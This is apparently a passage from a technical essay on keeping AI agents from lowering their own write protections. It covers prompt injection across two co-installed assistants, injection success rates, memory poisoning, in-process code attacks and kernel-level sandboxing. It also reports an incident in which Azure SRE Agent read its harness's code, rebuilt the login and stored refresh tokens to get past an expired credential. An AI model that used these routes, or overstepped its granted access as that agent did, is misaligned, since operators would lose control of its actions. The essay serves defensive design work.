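Even if an assistant refuses to edit its own settings, prompt injection can lower its protection through a second assistant on the same machine. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could trick assistants such as Copilot and Claude Code, installed on the same computer, into changing each other's configuration. Each assistant may treat the other's settings as ordinary files, so one injected instruction could lead the first to loosen the second's settings, and the second could then loosen the first's. By Biba's rule, each assistant's settings are then only as trustworthy as the least trusted text that the other reads.

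This is harder to repair because no single vendor controls both assistants. Each vendor would have to recognise and protect the other's files, including those of products that don't exist yet. In September 2025, Rehberger considered the attack possible with the tools and defaults of the time and "not well mitigated across the board". Repairing the three flaws above does not close this route, but a user can close it by running each assistant in a container that has no access to the other's files.

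Joshi's catalogue includes two rules that would prevent much of this. Standing permissions must stay out of the model's reach, and extensions, including imported settings, must get no permissions until the user decides to trust them. Joshi's own software satisfied both rules in a self-assessment, though it failed 14 of the 30 items.

### How much a resistant model helps

If a tool can write the setting and nothing blocks the call, the protection depends on the model refusing to make that call. The best models have become much better at this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a benchmark on which attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among models from other companies, Muse Spark did best at 16.5% within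 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. These numbers come from Anthropic's own system card for Opus 5.

Newer and more independent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests whose latest model reports date from November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models did almost as well. The rate was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. If the shop replaced one of the Gemini models with Nemotron to save money, an attacker's chances would rise about fortyfold, with no change to the agent's code.

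The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the model's responses, succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. The 7.03% is about fourteen times the single-attempt rate against the same model on the benchmark Schneier quotes.

Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if attempts were independent. Within 15 attempts, the measured success rate rises from 0.2% to 2.0% in one case and from 0.5% to 5.5% in the other, while independent attempts would give about 3.0% and 7.2%. A likely reason is that some attacks work fairly often and most hardly ever do, so repeating an attack that has failed helps less than it would if every attack had the same chance of working. However, an attacker who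 finds one that works can reuse it on every agent built on the same model.

Large public competitions are good at finding such attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and also had to hide the attacks from the user. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

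An agent can be vulnerable to prompt injection even if a test measures an attack success rate of zero. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code's automatic approval mode that Anthropic commissioned. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. Rehberger then tried a targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in *n* independent trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. That would be 0.4% for 720 runs, or about 4% if we count only the 72 different scenarios. Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. Rehberger's attack differed because it contained no instruction to do harm and instead set up the situation so that the model's ordinary problem-solving led to the harmful step.

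An agent with a memory can also give the attacker further attempts, because it may reread hostile text in later sessions. Hossain and Mahmud stored a conversation in which an agent had read a poisoned page. They then searched the memory with three queries. All three returned the injected text when the memory contained the whole conversation, but none did when it left out tool output and any reply written after the agent had read untrusted content. Hostile text in the user's own message got through in every version of the memory.

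The two kinds of defence affect different parts of the attacker's chance of success:

P(an attempt lowers the protection) = P(the model makes the call) × P(the call changes the setting, if the model makes it)

Training reduces the first factor, but an attacker can raise it again with better wording, and it can change whenever the shop switches to another model. If no tool can reach the setting, the second factor is zero, and so is the product, even for a model that gives in to the injection 94.3% of the time. The attacker's wording can't change the second factor, because it depends on the tools' code and permissions.

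A developer can be wrong about the second factor, as the vendors of the coding assistants were. A missed write path usually works every time for anyone who finds it, but once the developer closes it, it stops working for everyone. Training a model to resist one attack is a less complete fix, because a variation may still succeed. The shop can also look for write paths by reading the code of a handful of tools, whereas nobody can list every text a customer might send. The shop has to repeat the search when it adds or changes a tool, as the example of the configuration tool shows.

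The model's own resistance to prompt injection matters most for the writes that the agent is supposed to make. The support agent has to be able to close tickets, so the shop can't block that action entirely. If a customer persuades the agent to close somebody else's complaint, the call passes the check with WRITE_MODE still set to "tickets". A narrower tool could limit the agent to the ticket it is currently handling, but the shop would still depend on the model's judgement for changes to that ticket.

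## What changes when the attacker can run code in the agent's process?

The configuration tool that refuses to change WRITE_MODE works because its code behaves the same way whatever the model asks for. An attacker who can run code in the agent's process can change that behavior, or bypass the tool and set WRITE_MODE to "all" directly in memory. A second check to guard the first doesn't help, because the attacker can rewrite that one too. Restoring the protection requires confining the attacker's code.

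### From a tool call to running code

An input-only attacker can run code in the agent's process through a tool that executes code the model has written. Suppose the shop wants the support agent to calculate partial refunds. Language models make mistakes in arithmetic, so a developer adds a tool that runs a few lines of Python. The quickest way to build it is to run those lines in the Python interpreter already running the agent. A hostile ticket can then lead the model to write a line that sets the program variable to "all", and that line has the same access to memory as the developer's own code.

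The check at step 4 of the agent loop receives this call before it runs, but it can inspect only the text of the code. The code could evade a filter that rejects any mention of WRITE_MODE by assembling that name while running, or by replacing the checking function without mentioning the setting.

An agent can run its own code through tools that don't look like code tools, for example by editing a project and running its tests, or by writing an extension and loading it. Hossain and Mahmud tell anyone who relies on their safeguard not to give the agent a shell. In October 2026 they also locked the setting that controls which skills may run code, so the agent can't change it.

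The developer of the refund tool has two other options. The tool could start a separate Python process for each calculation, called a child process, or it could start that process under a different operating-system account. The choice determines what hostile code can change:

| Where the model's code runs | Program variables and checking function | Files | Other processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process | can change both directly | can change whatever the agent's account can | can stop any process under the agent's account |
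| In a child process under the agent's account | can't change them directly, but may reach them through a debugging interface | can change whatever the agent's account can | can stop any process under the agent's account, including the agent |
| In a process under another account | can't change them | can change only what the other account can | can stop only the other account's processes |

A child process has its own memory and normally gets a copy of the agent's environment variables. If the refund code sets WRITE_MODE to "all" in the child process, only the copy changes, and it disappears when the process ends. This contains most accidents, but hostile code can edit the settings file or the agent's program files, and those changes take effect the next time the agent starts.

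It may not have to wait, because operating systems have traditionally let a process read and change the memory of others under the same account so that debuggers can work. The Linux kernel documentation page *Yama* calls it a "particularly troubling weakness" that a single user can examine the memory and running state of any of their processes. Yama, an optional part of Linux, can restrict this access, but it doesn't protect the settings file.

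Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has a similar weakness. According to Node.js' *Permissions*, a process denied every permission can still force another Node.js process under the same user to open its debugger. Anyone who can connect to the debugger can run code in the second process. *Permissions* recommends running the two processes under different users.

Running the refund code under a different account closes these routes, provided that account has no administrator rights, no write access to the agent's files and no copy of the database password. An attacker who fully controls the refund process can still write anything into the result it returns, which the agent loop adds to the text the model reads, but this gives them only the powers of an input-only attacker.

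### Private variables, frozen objects and one-time flags

Developers often try to protect a setting in memory with features of the programming language. They can make the variable *private*, so that only certain parts of the program are supposed to use it. They can *freeze* the object that holds it, so that later changes to the object fail. Or they can write a function that sets the value once, records this in a flag, and rejects later calls.

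These guards prevent mistakes. If a new colleague writes a line that changes WRITE_MODE during a session, the program stops with an error instead of quietly lowering its protection. The guards can also remain effective against a hostile ticket, as long as no tool turns the ticket's text into code.

Some of the guards are only conventions, which hostile code in the same process can ignore. In Python, a leading underscore marks a variable that other programmers should leave alone, but the interpreter doesn't enforce this. A one-time flag is usually another variable, so code that can change the setting can reset the flag first.

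JavaScript is stricter, because code outside a class can't read its private fields and no function can unfreeze a frozen object. But the attacker doesn't need to change the frozen object if they can change the code that uses it. For example, hostile code may be able to replace the checking function, or a built-in function that the check uses to compare text. The frozen object then still contains "tickets", but it no longer affects the check's result. Most languages can also load native code, machine instructions that don't have to follow the language's rules and can write to any memory the process can.

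Some agent software includes more elaborate locks. Alfredo Metere's *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* presents a runtime with a "bootstrap seal" and a function that locks its trust root, which it uses to verify the signatures on extensions. Metere reports that the runtime detected every attack in his main tests. But his threat model excludes attackers who have compromised the host process, so the tests don't show how well the seal would hold against a malicious library.

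### What Python, Java and Node.js promise

Python's *audit hooks* look harder to remove. An audit hook is a function that the interpreter calls when a program takes certain actions, such as opening a file, importing a module or altering a class. The hook can record the action or stop it by raising an error. Under the design in *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), nobody can remove or replace a hook once a program has added it. The shop could use one to block any attempt to open the settings file for writing.

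Even so, Dower writes that "This is not sandboxing", meaning that audit hooks are not designed to confine hostile code. The hooks are stored in the process's own memory, and a standard Python module called ctypes lets a program access any part of that memory. More generally, a sandbox has to keep certain functions away from hostile code, but Python needs many of the same functions for its normal work. For example, Python has to turn text into executable code to import modules from their source files, and as long as it has that ability, hostile code has too many indirect ways to get at it. According to Dower, every past attempt to sandbox CPython, the standard version of Python, had failed.

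A security competition later used audit hooks to build a sandbox. Python developer vstinner (2021) wrote that this led to multiple reports to Python's security team, and that the design explicitly excludes such use. Hooks are still useful for detection, which Dower considers much more important than early prevention when someone has broken in. A hook that sends a record to another machine could alert the shop to a change in the checking function, provided the hook runs before the attacker disables it.

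Java's designers built the Security Manager to stop hostile code. It was part of Java from version 1.0 and let web browsers run applets (small programs downloaded from strangers) without giving them access to the user's files. Java also checks how programs use memory, so an applet couldn't simply overwrite the manager's variables. The Security Manager was therefore a much more serious attempt at an in-process reference monitor than a frozen object or an audit hook.

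Every operation involving a protected resource had to consult the manager. This was practical when Java had eight core packages, but by the time *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) proposed permanently disabling the manager, more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions. More than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, for example so that a program without permission to read files could still look up a time zone. A mistake in any of these methods could let code bypass the manager. *JEP 411* (OpenJDK, 2021) also notes that some permissions allowed a series of individually safe operations whose combined effect should have required a stronger permission.

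OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, citing its "lack of efficacy against malicious intent" among other reasons, and disabled it in Java 24. Hardly anyone was using it, it was slow and took a lot of work to maintain, and browsers had stopped running applets, so its withdrawal doesn't prove that an in-process monitor can never work. The withdrawal is better evidence for Anderson's requirement that the monitor be small enough to verify, because a thousand checks scattered across a growing library are hard to verify. The proposals to deprecate and disable the Security Manager both recommend isolating Java programs from outside the process, for example with containers.

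The permission model in Node.js is meant to do less. If the operator switches it on, a program can't write files, start other processes or load native code without permission. The Node.js documentation compares it to a seat belt, because it keeps trusted code from using resources by accident but comes with no guarantees if the code is malicious. The general Node.js threat model treats all the code Node.js is asked to run as trusted, including every package a developer installs from the npm registry, so the poisoned date library would count as trusted code.

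A Node.js program can also drop a permission while it is running, but this affects only later checks. Files that are already open stay open, and the program can keep using some of them without passing a check. The documentation calls dropping a permission "irreversible", so a developer could easily mistake it for a one-way restriction that hostile code can't lift. The permission model also follows symbolic links (files that point to other files), even when they lead outside the permitted folders. Node.js also has a vm module, which runs code with its own set of global variables, but Node.js' *VM (executing JavaScript)* states that it "is not a security mechanism". A one-way restriction can bind hostile code only if it is held somewhere that code can't write, such as the operating system's kernel.

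### An agent that rebuilt its own login

In one incident, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in cloud services, got around its safeguards without changing them. The software around the model, which Microsoft calls the harness, was supposed to fetch the agent's credentials and determine how much authority they gave it.

During an early test, the agent was preparing a proposed change to a code repository when the short-lived GitHub token issued by the harness expired. The agent read the harness's source code, figured out the login procedure and rebuilt it. It then asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens in its files for reuse. One was a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain more access tokens without another login.

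Nobody was attacking the agent, and the human who completed the login was a researcher on the project. The incident was possible because the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote were all on one machine. Microsoft had inherited this arrangement from coding assistants, where a person is usually watching.

Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the process would not have solved the problem. Even if a policy hook examines every command before it runs, the agent can inspect the hook and then change it, disable it or bypass it. The incident demonstrates only a bypass. Microsoft doesn't describe testing a stricter check, and a rule that kept the agent from reading the harness's source might have stopped this particular run.

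It probably wouldn't have stopped the next one. The login procedure was OAuth's device-code flow, a public standard that a capable model may be able to implement from memory. The agent could also look for another tool the rule didn't cover. Microsoft recently closed a similar gap, where an action blocked in one tool was still possible through a different execution channel that bypassed the hooks. It has since moved the tools and the model's code into a separate virtual machine.

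### Code that is confined by construction

Microsoft's argument depends on code in the same process being able to reach the check, which it normally can. But a check can safely share a process with hostile code if someone has made sure beforehand that the code contains no instruction that can reach the check.

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, showed how to do this with ordinary machine code. They found that putting modules that constantly call one another in separate address spaces made switching between them too slow, so they gave each distrusted module its own region of a shared address space and modified its machine code to keep it from writing or jumping outside that region. This is called *software fault isolation*.

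For example, suppose a module has the region from address 5000 to 5999. Before every instruction that writes to memory, the rewriting tool inserts a calculation that forces the address into this range:

safe address = start of region + (requested address mod size of region)

If the agent keeps its copy of WRITE_MODE at address 7312 and the module tries to write there, the calculation gives 5000 + (7312 mod 1000) = 5312. The write lands in the module's own memory, and the setting doesn't change. Real systems use regions whose size is a power of two, so the processor can compute the new address by replacing a few binary digits.

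Hostile code might try to jump past the calculation, directly to the write. One way to prevent this is to divide the code into small blocks, allow jumps only to the start of a block, and keep each write in the same block as the calculation that guards it. A separate verifier can then check the code before it runs and reject any module with an unguarded write or jump, so nobody has to trust the tool that inserted the guards. The verifier can also be quite short, which makes Anderson's third requirement much easier to meet than it was for Java. Yedidia's *Lightweight Fault Isolation* lists the size of the trusted code, along with speed, among the things such systems must optimise.

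An *inlined reference monitor* extends this idea from rules about memory addresses to other rules. A tool rewrites the untrusted program to insert a check before each operation that the rule covers. The rule can depend on what the program has already done. For instance, it might forbid sending messages after reading the customer table. The inserted code then has to record whether the program has read the table, and the rest of the program must be unable to change that record or jump past the check. This requires the same kind of confinement as software fault isolation.

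WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers and many servers can run, has confinement built in. A module refers to locations in its memory by their distance from the start, and the software that runs it stops any access beyond the end. The format has no instruction for writing to the rest of the process's memory. To open a file or send a message, the module has to call a function that the host program provides. Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues describe WebAssembly and Native Client, an earlier system for confining machine code, as toolkits for restricting untrusted components to their own regions of memory.

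The shop could contain the poisoned date library this way by compiling it to WebAssembly and providing no host functions. The agent would pass text to the library and get a date back. The library would still run in the agent's process, but it couldn't change the program variable or replace the checking function. It could still return the wrong date, so the agent would have to treat its output as untrusted input.

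This works only if all the untrusted code is confined. If the shop also loads an ordinary native library from the same stranger, that library can write to the whole process. The host functions need as much care as the agent's tools, because a function that runs any command it receives would make the confinement pointless. The software that runs or verifies the modules becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a bug there could let hostile code out. This confinement is also better at preventing writes than at keeping secrets, because some attacks infer memory contents from side effects of how the processor works. That matters more for a password than for WRITE_MODE, which the attacker needs to change, not just read.

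A general shell tool can't meet these conditions, because its purpose is to start programs already on the machine. Nobody has rewritten or verified those programs to confine them, and they run with all the account's permissions. A Python tool that uses the agent's own interpreter has a similar problem, because the model's code shares the interpreter's objects with the agent and can load native libraries.

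The developer of the refund tool can avoid this problem by compiling a second Python interpreter to WebAssembly and running the model's calculations inside it. The model's code could then change anything in that interpreter without affecting the agent. This is enough for arithmetic, but Azure SRE Agent has to use git and Azure's command-line program on real repositories and servers. Host functions could give confined code access to these, but they would then have to restrict which repositories and servers the code may change. A mistake in one of those functions could let the model's code make a forbidden change without touching the agent's memory.

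## Which restrictions can a process not lift from itself?

A process cannot lift a restriction that the operating system's kernel stores and provides no way to remove. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and ordinary processes can't write to its memory. A process can limit itself by making a *system call*, a request to the kernel, for example to restrict its writing to one folder from then on. The kernel records the limit and checks it each time the process tries to open a file. Hostile code that later runs in the process can overwrite every variable there, but it can't overwrite the kernel's record. It can also use system calls to add limits, but no system call removes them.

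Let L(t) be the set of operations that the limit allows at time t. A *one-way restriction* guarantees that

L(t) ⊆ L(s) whenever t is later than s,

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". The kernel ensures this by combining each new limit R with the old one and keeping only the operations that both allow:

new L = old L ∩ R

If hostile code requests a new limit that allows everything, the old limit stays in force. This guarantee covers only the limit. The kernel also applies ordinary file permissions, which can become looser. If an administrator gives the agent's account access to another folder, the process can use that folder as long as the limit allows it.

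### The mechanisms in Linux and BSD

Linux and the BSD operating systems have several such restrictions. "Nobody" in the last column means the limit lasts as long as the process does. A restarted agent is a new process, so something has to apply the limit again.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Do child processes inherit it? | Who can undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| securelevel (BSD) | dangerous operations on the whole machine, such as writing to raw memory | it covers every process | the *init* process, which starts all the others, or anyone who can reboot |
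| no_new_privs (Linux) | gaining privileges by starting a program | yes | nobody |
| seccomp filter (Linux) | which system calls a process may make | yes | nobody |
| Landlock (Linux) | files, network ports, signals and special privileges | yes | nobody |
| pledge (OpenBSD) | groups of operations, such as networking | copies of the process do; a new program gets a separate list | nobody |
| unveil (OpenBSD) | which files and folders a process can reach | copies of the process do; a new program may not | nobody, once the process has locked the list |
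| Capsicum (FreeBSD) | everything except the use of files and connections the process holds | yes | nobody |

Securelevel is a single number for the machine, and any administrator process can raise it. The shop could mark its settings file as unchangeable and then raise the level, after which even an administrator's account couldn't remove the mark. FreeBSD has a build option, meant for automated tests, that adds a way to lower the level, so the restriction is one-way only on kernels built without that option.

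The Linux flag no_new_privs blocks one way for a process to gain privileges. Some programs run with their owner's privileges, often an administrator's, no matter who starts them. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag*, a process that has set the flag gains no privileges by starting such a program, and neither do its descendants.

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs before every system call a filtered process makes. Unless a process has a particular administrator privilege, it must set no_new_privs before installing a filter. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that this prevents a process from imposing a filter on a more privileged program. Such a filter could, for example, make the program's attempt to drop its privileges appear to succeed when it had failed.

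Seccomp can keep an agent from starting other programs, but it can't confine its writes to one folder. A process passes a file name to the kernel as an address in its own memory, and the filter receives only the address. Kerrisk (2023), in *System Programming for Linux Containers*, attributes this to a race condition. If the filter did read the name, another thread (a second line of execution in the same process) could change it between the check and the use.

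Landlock fills this gap because its rules apply to the folders themselves. Each call adds a layer, and the kernel allows access only if every layer does. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) also describes protection for other processes. A restricted process can debug only processes under the same limits or tighter ones, and an optional rule keeps it from sending signals to processes outside its own group. These limits block two of the ways a child process under the agent's account could interfere with the agent.

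OpenBSD's pledge is coarser, sorting operations into about three dozen groups. According to *pledge(2)*, the kernel usually kills a process that tries to use a group it has given up. A developer who lets a pledged process start other programs also has to set pledge's second list for those programs, which otherwise start without a pledge. Unveil, the companion to pledge for files, lets a process add paths until it locks the list, so the restriction is irreversible only after that.

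Capsicum takes away all the access that comes with a process's user account and leaves the process only the files and connections it already has open. This suits a program that can open everything it needs in advance, but it is awkward for a coding agent, which doesn't know at the start which files the user will ask about.

### The support agent at startup

Suppose the shop runs the support agent on Linux and wants to use Landlock to protect the settings file and the agent's program files. It could start the agent like this:

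1. The process manager starts a short launcher, which the shop wrote and which loads no outside libraries.
2. The launcher closes any open files that the agent won't need and sets no_new_privs.
3. It creates a Landlock policy that lets the agent read its program and settings files, write only in a temporary folder, and connect only to the ports used by the database and the model's server.
4. It applies the policy and exits with an error if any part of this fails.
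5. It replaces itself with the agent, which inherits the restriction.
6. The agent reads WRITE_MODE, loads its libraries, connects to the database and fetches the first ticket.

Step 4 departs from Salaün's example code, which uses whatever protection the kernel supports and continues without any if Landlock is missing. That is sensible for software that has to run on strangers' machines, where some protection is better than none. But for the shop, an agent that silently starts without the restriction is worse than one that doesn't start, because the shop relies on that restriction.

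The launcher is needed because the date library might be poisoned. According to RubyDoc.info's *pledge*, the Ruby interface to pledge is designed for a simpler arrangement, in which a program needs many operations while it initialises and fewer once it accepts user input. If the support agent applied its restriction just before the first ticket, the restriction would be in place before any customer input arrived. But a library can run code as soon as the agent loads it, so a poisoned one would run before the restriction took effect. Kerrisk describes installing a filter as a declaration that one doesn't trust the code that runs next, and the shop should count its libraries as part of that untrusted code.

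The agent can still tighten the limit later. Once it has loaded everything, it could add a seccomp filter that blocks it from starting new programs, since the ticket tool never needs to start any.

Now suppose a developer applies the restriction from inside the agent, after it has worked through the tickets that arrived overnight. If the agent has the refund tool that runs Python in its own process, one hostile ticket could lead to code that

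- edits the settings file, which the later restriction will then faithfully protect,
- opens the settings file for writing and keeps it open,
- starts a separate process, which stays outside the restriction because it already exists, or
- replaces the function that is supposed to apply the restriction.

In the first three cases, the call to Landlock still succeeds and the agent's log looks normal. Threads cause a similar problem because Landlock by default restricts only the thread that makes the call and whatever that thread starts afterwards. A thread that hostile code had already started would remain unrestricted. Newer kernels have an option that covers all threads at once. The launcher avoids the problem because it has only one thread.

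Even with the right order, the poisoned library can still change the copy of WRITE_MODE in the agent's memory, but it can't rewrite the checking function on disk or edit the settings file to make the change last.

### What a kernel limit leaves open

Restrictions on opening files or making connections don't close those already open. An agent could therefore keep access to the database by connecting first and then giving up the right to make new connections. But any code in the process can use the open connection, and if that connection drops, the agent can't replace it.

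A process outside the restriction may also act on the agent's behalf. If the shop's process manager accepts commands from programs under the agent's account, hostile code can use it to run a script that edits the settings file, even though the agent's own restriction stays in place. A helper can also open a file and pass it to the agent through a local connection, which no_new_privs doesn't prevent. A Landlock policy can block some of these routes by restricting which local connections the agent may open, though existing connections are again exempt.

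All of these restrictions rely on the kernel. It satisfies Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor well, since every system call goes through it and the agent can't alter it. It fails the third, which is to be small enough to analyze and test completely, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. A flaw in any part of the kernel that the agent can reach might let hostile code remove its own restrictions. Seccomp reduces this risk by limiting the system calls that hostile code can try to exploit.

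The shop's orders are in a database on another server, and Landlock's most important limit here is that it can only allow or block the port. If it allows the port, the poisoned library can send the database any command that the agent's login permits. Landlock's network rules also specify ports, not servers, so letting the agent reach the model's server on the usual web port also lets it reach any website that uses that port. The kernel can enforce most of a coding agent's write protection if that protection covers local files, but the support agent has to rely on the permissions of its database login.

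### Authority that shrinks on delegation

Some agent software applies the same rule to *sub-agents*, helpers that an agent creates to do part of its work. If the support agent may write only tickets, a sub-agent it creates for complaints should not be able to write anything else. Otherwise a prompt-injected agent could get around its limits by creating a sub-agent with broader permissions.

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon runtime that enforces this. It is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about the code. Each agent has a *grant*, a record of what it may do, which the agent can't write. When the agent starts, the runtime creates a token for each power in the grant, and a tool that touches files or the network needs the matching token. To create a sub-agent, an agent must request a grant for it, and the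 runtime refuses if the requested grant is wider than the parent's in any respect.

Eisenach and colleagues prove that a sub-agent's grant never exceeds its parent's when the sub-agent is created, and that no agent can issue a grant to itself. The second theorem rules out what Hossain and Mahmud's agent did when it added the home directory to its own list of writable locations. A third theorem limits every descendant to the grant a human gave the first agent in the tree. This limit needs an adjustment because a sub-agent also receives access to its parent's own branches and mail, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. Without the adjustment, the theorem is false one level down, and the proof files include a counterexample.

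The theorems hold under these conditions:

- They cover only records that agents can produce. A human can later give a sub-agent more.
- When an existing agent receives a new grant, the runtime compares it with the grant of whoever issued it, who may be a grandparent. A sub-agent can therefore end up with more than its immediate parent.
- No agent holds the power called "wild", which includes an unconfined shell. An agent that has it can reach the record of its own grant with one command, and only a review step stands in the way.
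- The Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, Git and a few small pieces of C code work correctly.

Each theorem covers one check in the code. Eisenach and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that the checks together make the system secure. They assume that the attacker controls text and that the model follows any instruction in that text, so the result is strong for an attacker who can only supply input. They don't prove that a malicious Lean file is harmless while the runtime loads it.

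Eisenach and colleagues also measured how much the restrictions reduce performance. They gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In L3M, the model solved 41.7% of the tasks with a shell and no review. It solved 27.0% without a shell, using only tools whose effects the runtime could undo or had limited in advance. They conclude that the safer tools achieve about two thirds of the shell's performance, but the number of successful attempts was only just over half as high, at 18 against 34. The same model solved 59.5% in Claude Code with every permission check switched off. That gap doesn't reflect the restrictions alone, because Claude Code is a mature product and L3M is an untuned first version.

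Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, apply intersection to the people who set an agent's limits as well. The developer declares the most the agent may ever do, the operator grants part of that, and the system narrows it further to suit the situation:

effective permissions = developer's set ∩ operator's set ∩ set for this context

Suppose the support agent's developer allows it to write tickets and issue refunds, while the shop allows only tickets. The agent can then only write tickets. If the contractor adds "edit the rules table" to the shop's set, the agent gains nothing, because the developer's set doesn't include it. But if the contractor adds refunds, the agent can issue them, because the developer's set already allows them. Intersection blocks a permission added to one set only if another set excludes it.

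A central registry signs each agent's maximum set to keep a compromised agent from inventing its own limits. When an agent delegates, a trusted component called the Agent Kernel checks that the sub-agent's set fits within the parent's signed one. Zou and colleagues apply this argument to each delegation in turn and conclude that no sub-agent in the chain can exceed the first agent's maximum. They argue this in prose and leave a machine-checked proof for later.

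Their conclusion assumes that the registry's signing key is safe, that the attacker can't extract the keys the Agent Kernel holds, and that the agent has no other way to reach the model, its tools or its storage. A database password left in an environment variable would violate the last assumption, and Zou and colleagues make the operator responsible for preventing this. They also say the guarantee still holds if a developer builds AgentKernel into the agent as a library. That is doubtful against an in-process attacker, because the attacker could bypass the library's checks and, unless the developer uses the optional hardware protection, read its keys from memory.

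### Tasks that need more authority

A limit that can only tighten is inconvenient when a job needs more access than expected. The support agent may handle tickets all week and then need to correct the delivery address in an order. If its limit can't be loosened, the shop must either allow changes to orders from the start, which leaves orders exposed all week, or hand the correction to a person or another process.

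Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose a compromise in which the agent's authority can rise and fall inside a fixed boundary. The agent normally holds a small *baseline*. It can request more within an *envelope* set by its owner, and a separate component, the issuer, grants the extra authority as a *lease* that expires. In symbols,

baseline ⊆ authority held at time t ⊆ envelope.

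The agent can't widen the envelope. The organisation's security staff set a *ceiling* above it, which lists combinations of powers that no agent may hold. One rule forbids combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change things or send them out. The issuer applies this rule to the whole session. Once an agent has read private data, that access still counts after the agent gives it up, because the data may still be in the text the model reads. The list of what a session has touched can only grow, so it works like a one-way restriction.

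Extra authority also costs something. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A read lease could last up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20. The price per minute is

price = s × (the sum of weight × h over all the extra permissions held),

where s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination and h rises with repeated requests. The agent pays from a budget that refills slowly, and when the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. The model sees the prices, which might encourage it to choose a plan that needs less authority.

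Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a short simulation of a coding agent whose budget starts at 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. The agent receives a hostile message with instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. It obtains read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth, and it holds access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, which is ample time to copy them. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing the code, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet tested whether real models respond to the number of units each permission requires, or whether owners would make good decisions about the remaining requests.

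The ceiling and the spending limit don't depend on the model's cooperation, but they require every route by which the agent can act to go through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues consider this their most demanding assumption. The support agent currently doesn't meet it, because it holds a permanent database password. The baseline must also respect the ceiling. The shop's agent already has the forbidden combination before it requests anything extra, because it reads strangers' tickets, looks up customers' orders and writes to the ticket table. The shop would have to divide the work between two agents or choose a narrower ceiling.

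Prompt injection can also lead the agent to request a lease. The issuer grants the request without human approval as long as it is within the envelope and the budget has not run out. An input-only attacker can therefore do anything the envelope allows, but only for a limited time. If the shop's envelope includes correcting delivery addresses, a hostile ticket could make the agent redirect other customers' parcels for up to twenty minutes on a single lease.

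## What if the attacker can write the environment variables, the settings files or the database?

Anyone who can change the value that sets a safeguard's strictness controls the safeguard. If the shop's contractor edits a row in the rules table so that the agent may delete tickets, the checking function reads the new row, applies it correctly and allows the deletion. Kernel restrictions on the agent don't prevent this, because the contractor makes the change from a different process, usually on a different machine.

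What an attacker needs depends on where the setting is stored. The table compares six common places. "A new start" means that the agent's process must restart before the change takes effect.

| Where the setting is | Who can normally write it | When the safeguard reads it | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant in the code | developers, the build system, anyone who can write the installed program files | when the program loads | write access to the source, the build or the program files, plus a new start; or code in the process |
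| Program variable | any code in the agent's process | at every call | code in the process, or debugging access to it |
| Environment variable | whoever configures the deployment, and the process that starts the agent; the agent can change its own copy | usually once, at start | write access to the deployment's value, plus a new start; or the power to launch the agent |
| Settings file | the file's owner, administrators, often the agent's own account; for a file in a shared project, every contributor | at start or at every call | write access to the file or its folder, plus a new start if the agent reads it once |
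| Database row | every login with update rights on the table, the table's owner, database administrators | usually at every call | one of those logins, or a tool that uses one |
| Remote configuration service | staff with accounts on the service, holders of its write keys, the company that runs it | at start, then every few seconds or minutes | a staff account, a write key, or control of the address from which the agent fetches settings |

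One setting often passes through several of these places. The shop keeps WRITE_MODE in a file, the process manager copies it into an environment variable, and the agent copies that into a program variable. An attacker needs to change only one of the three, so by Biba's rule the setting is only as trustworthy as the least trusted writer of any of them.

If the write-protection setting comes from a remote service and the agent can't reach that service, it has to use the last value it fetched, a default, or nothing. If the default is permissive, an attacker can lower the protection by blocking the connection, without writing to the service.

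### Reading once or at every call

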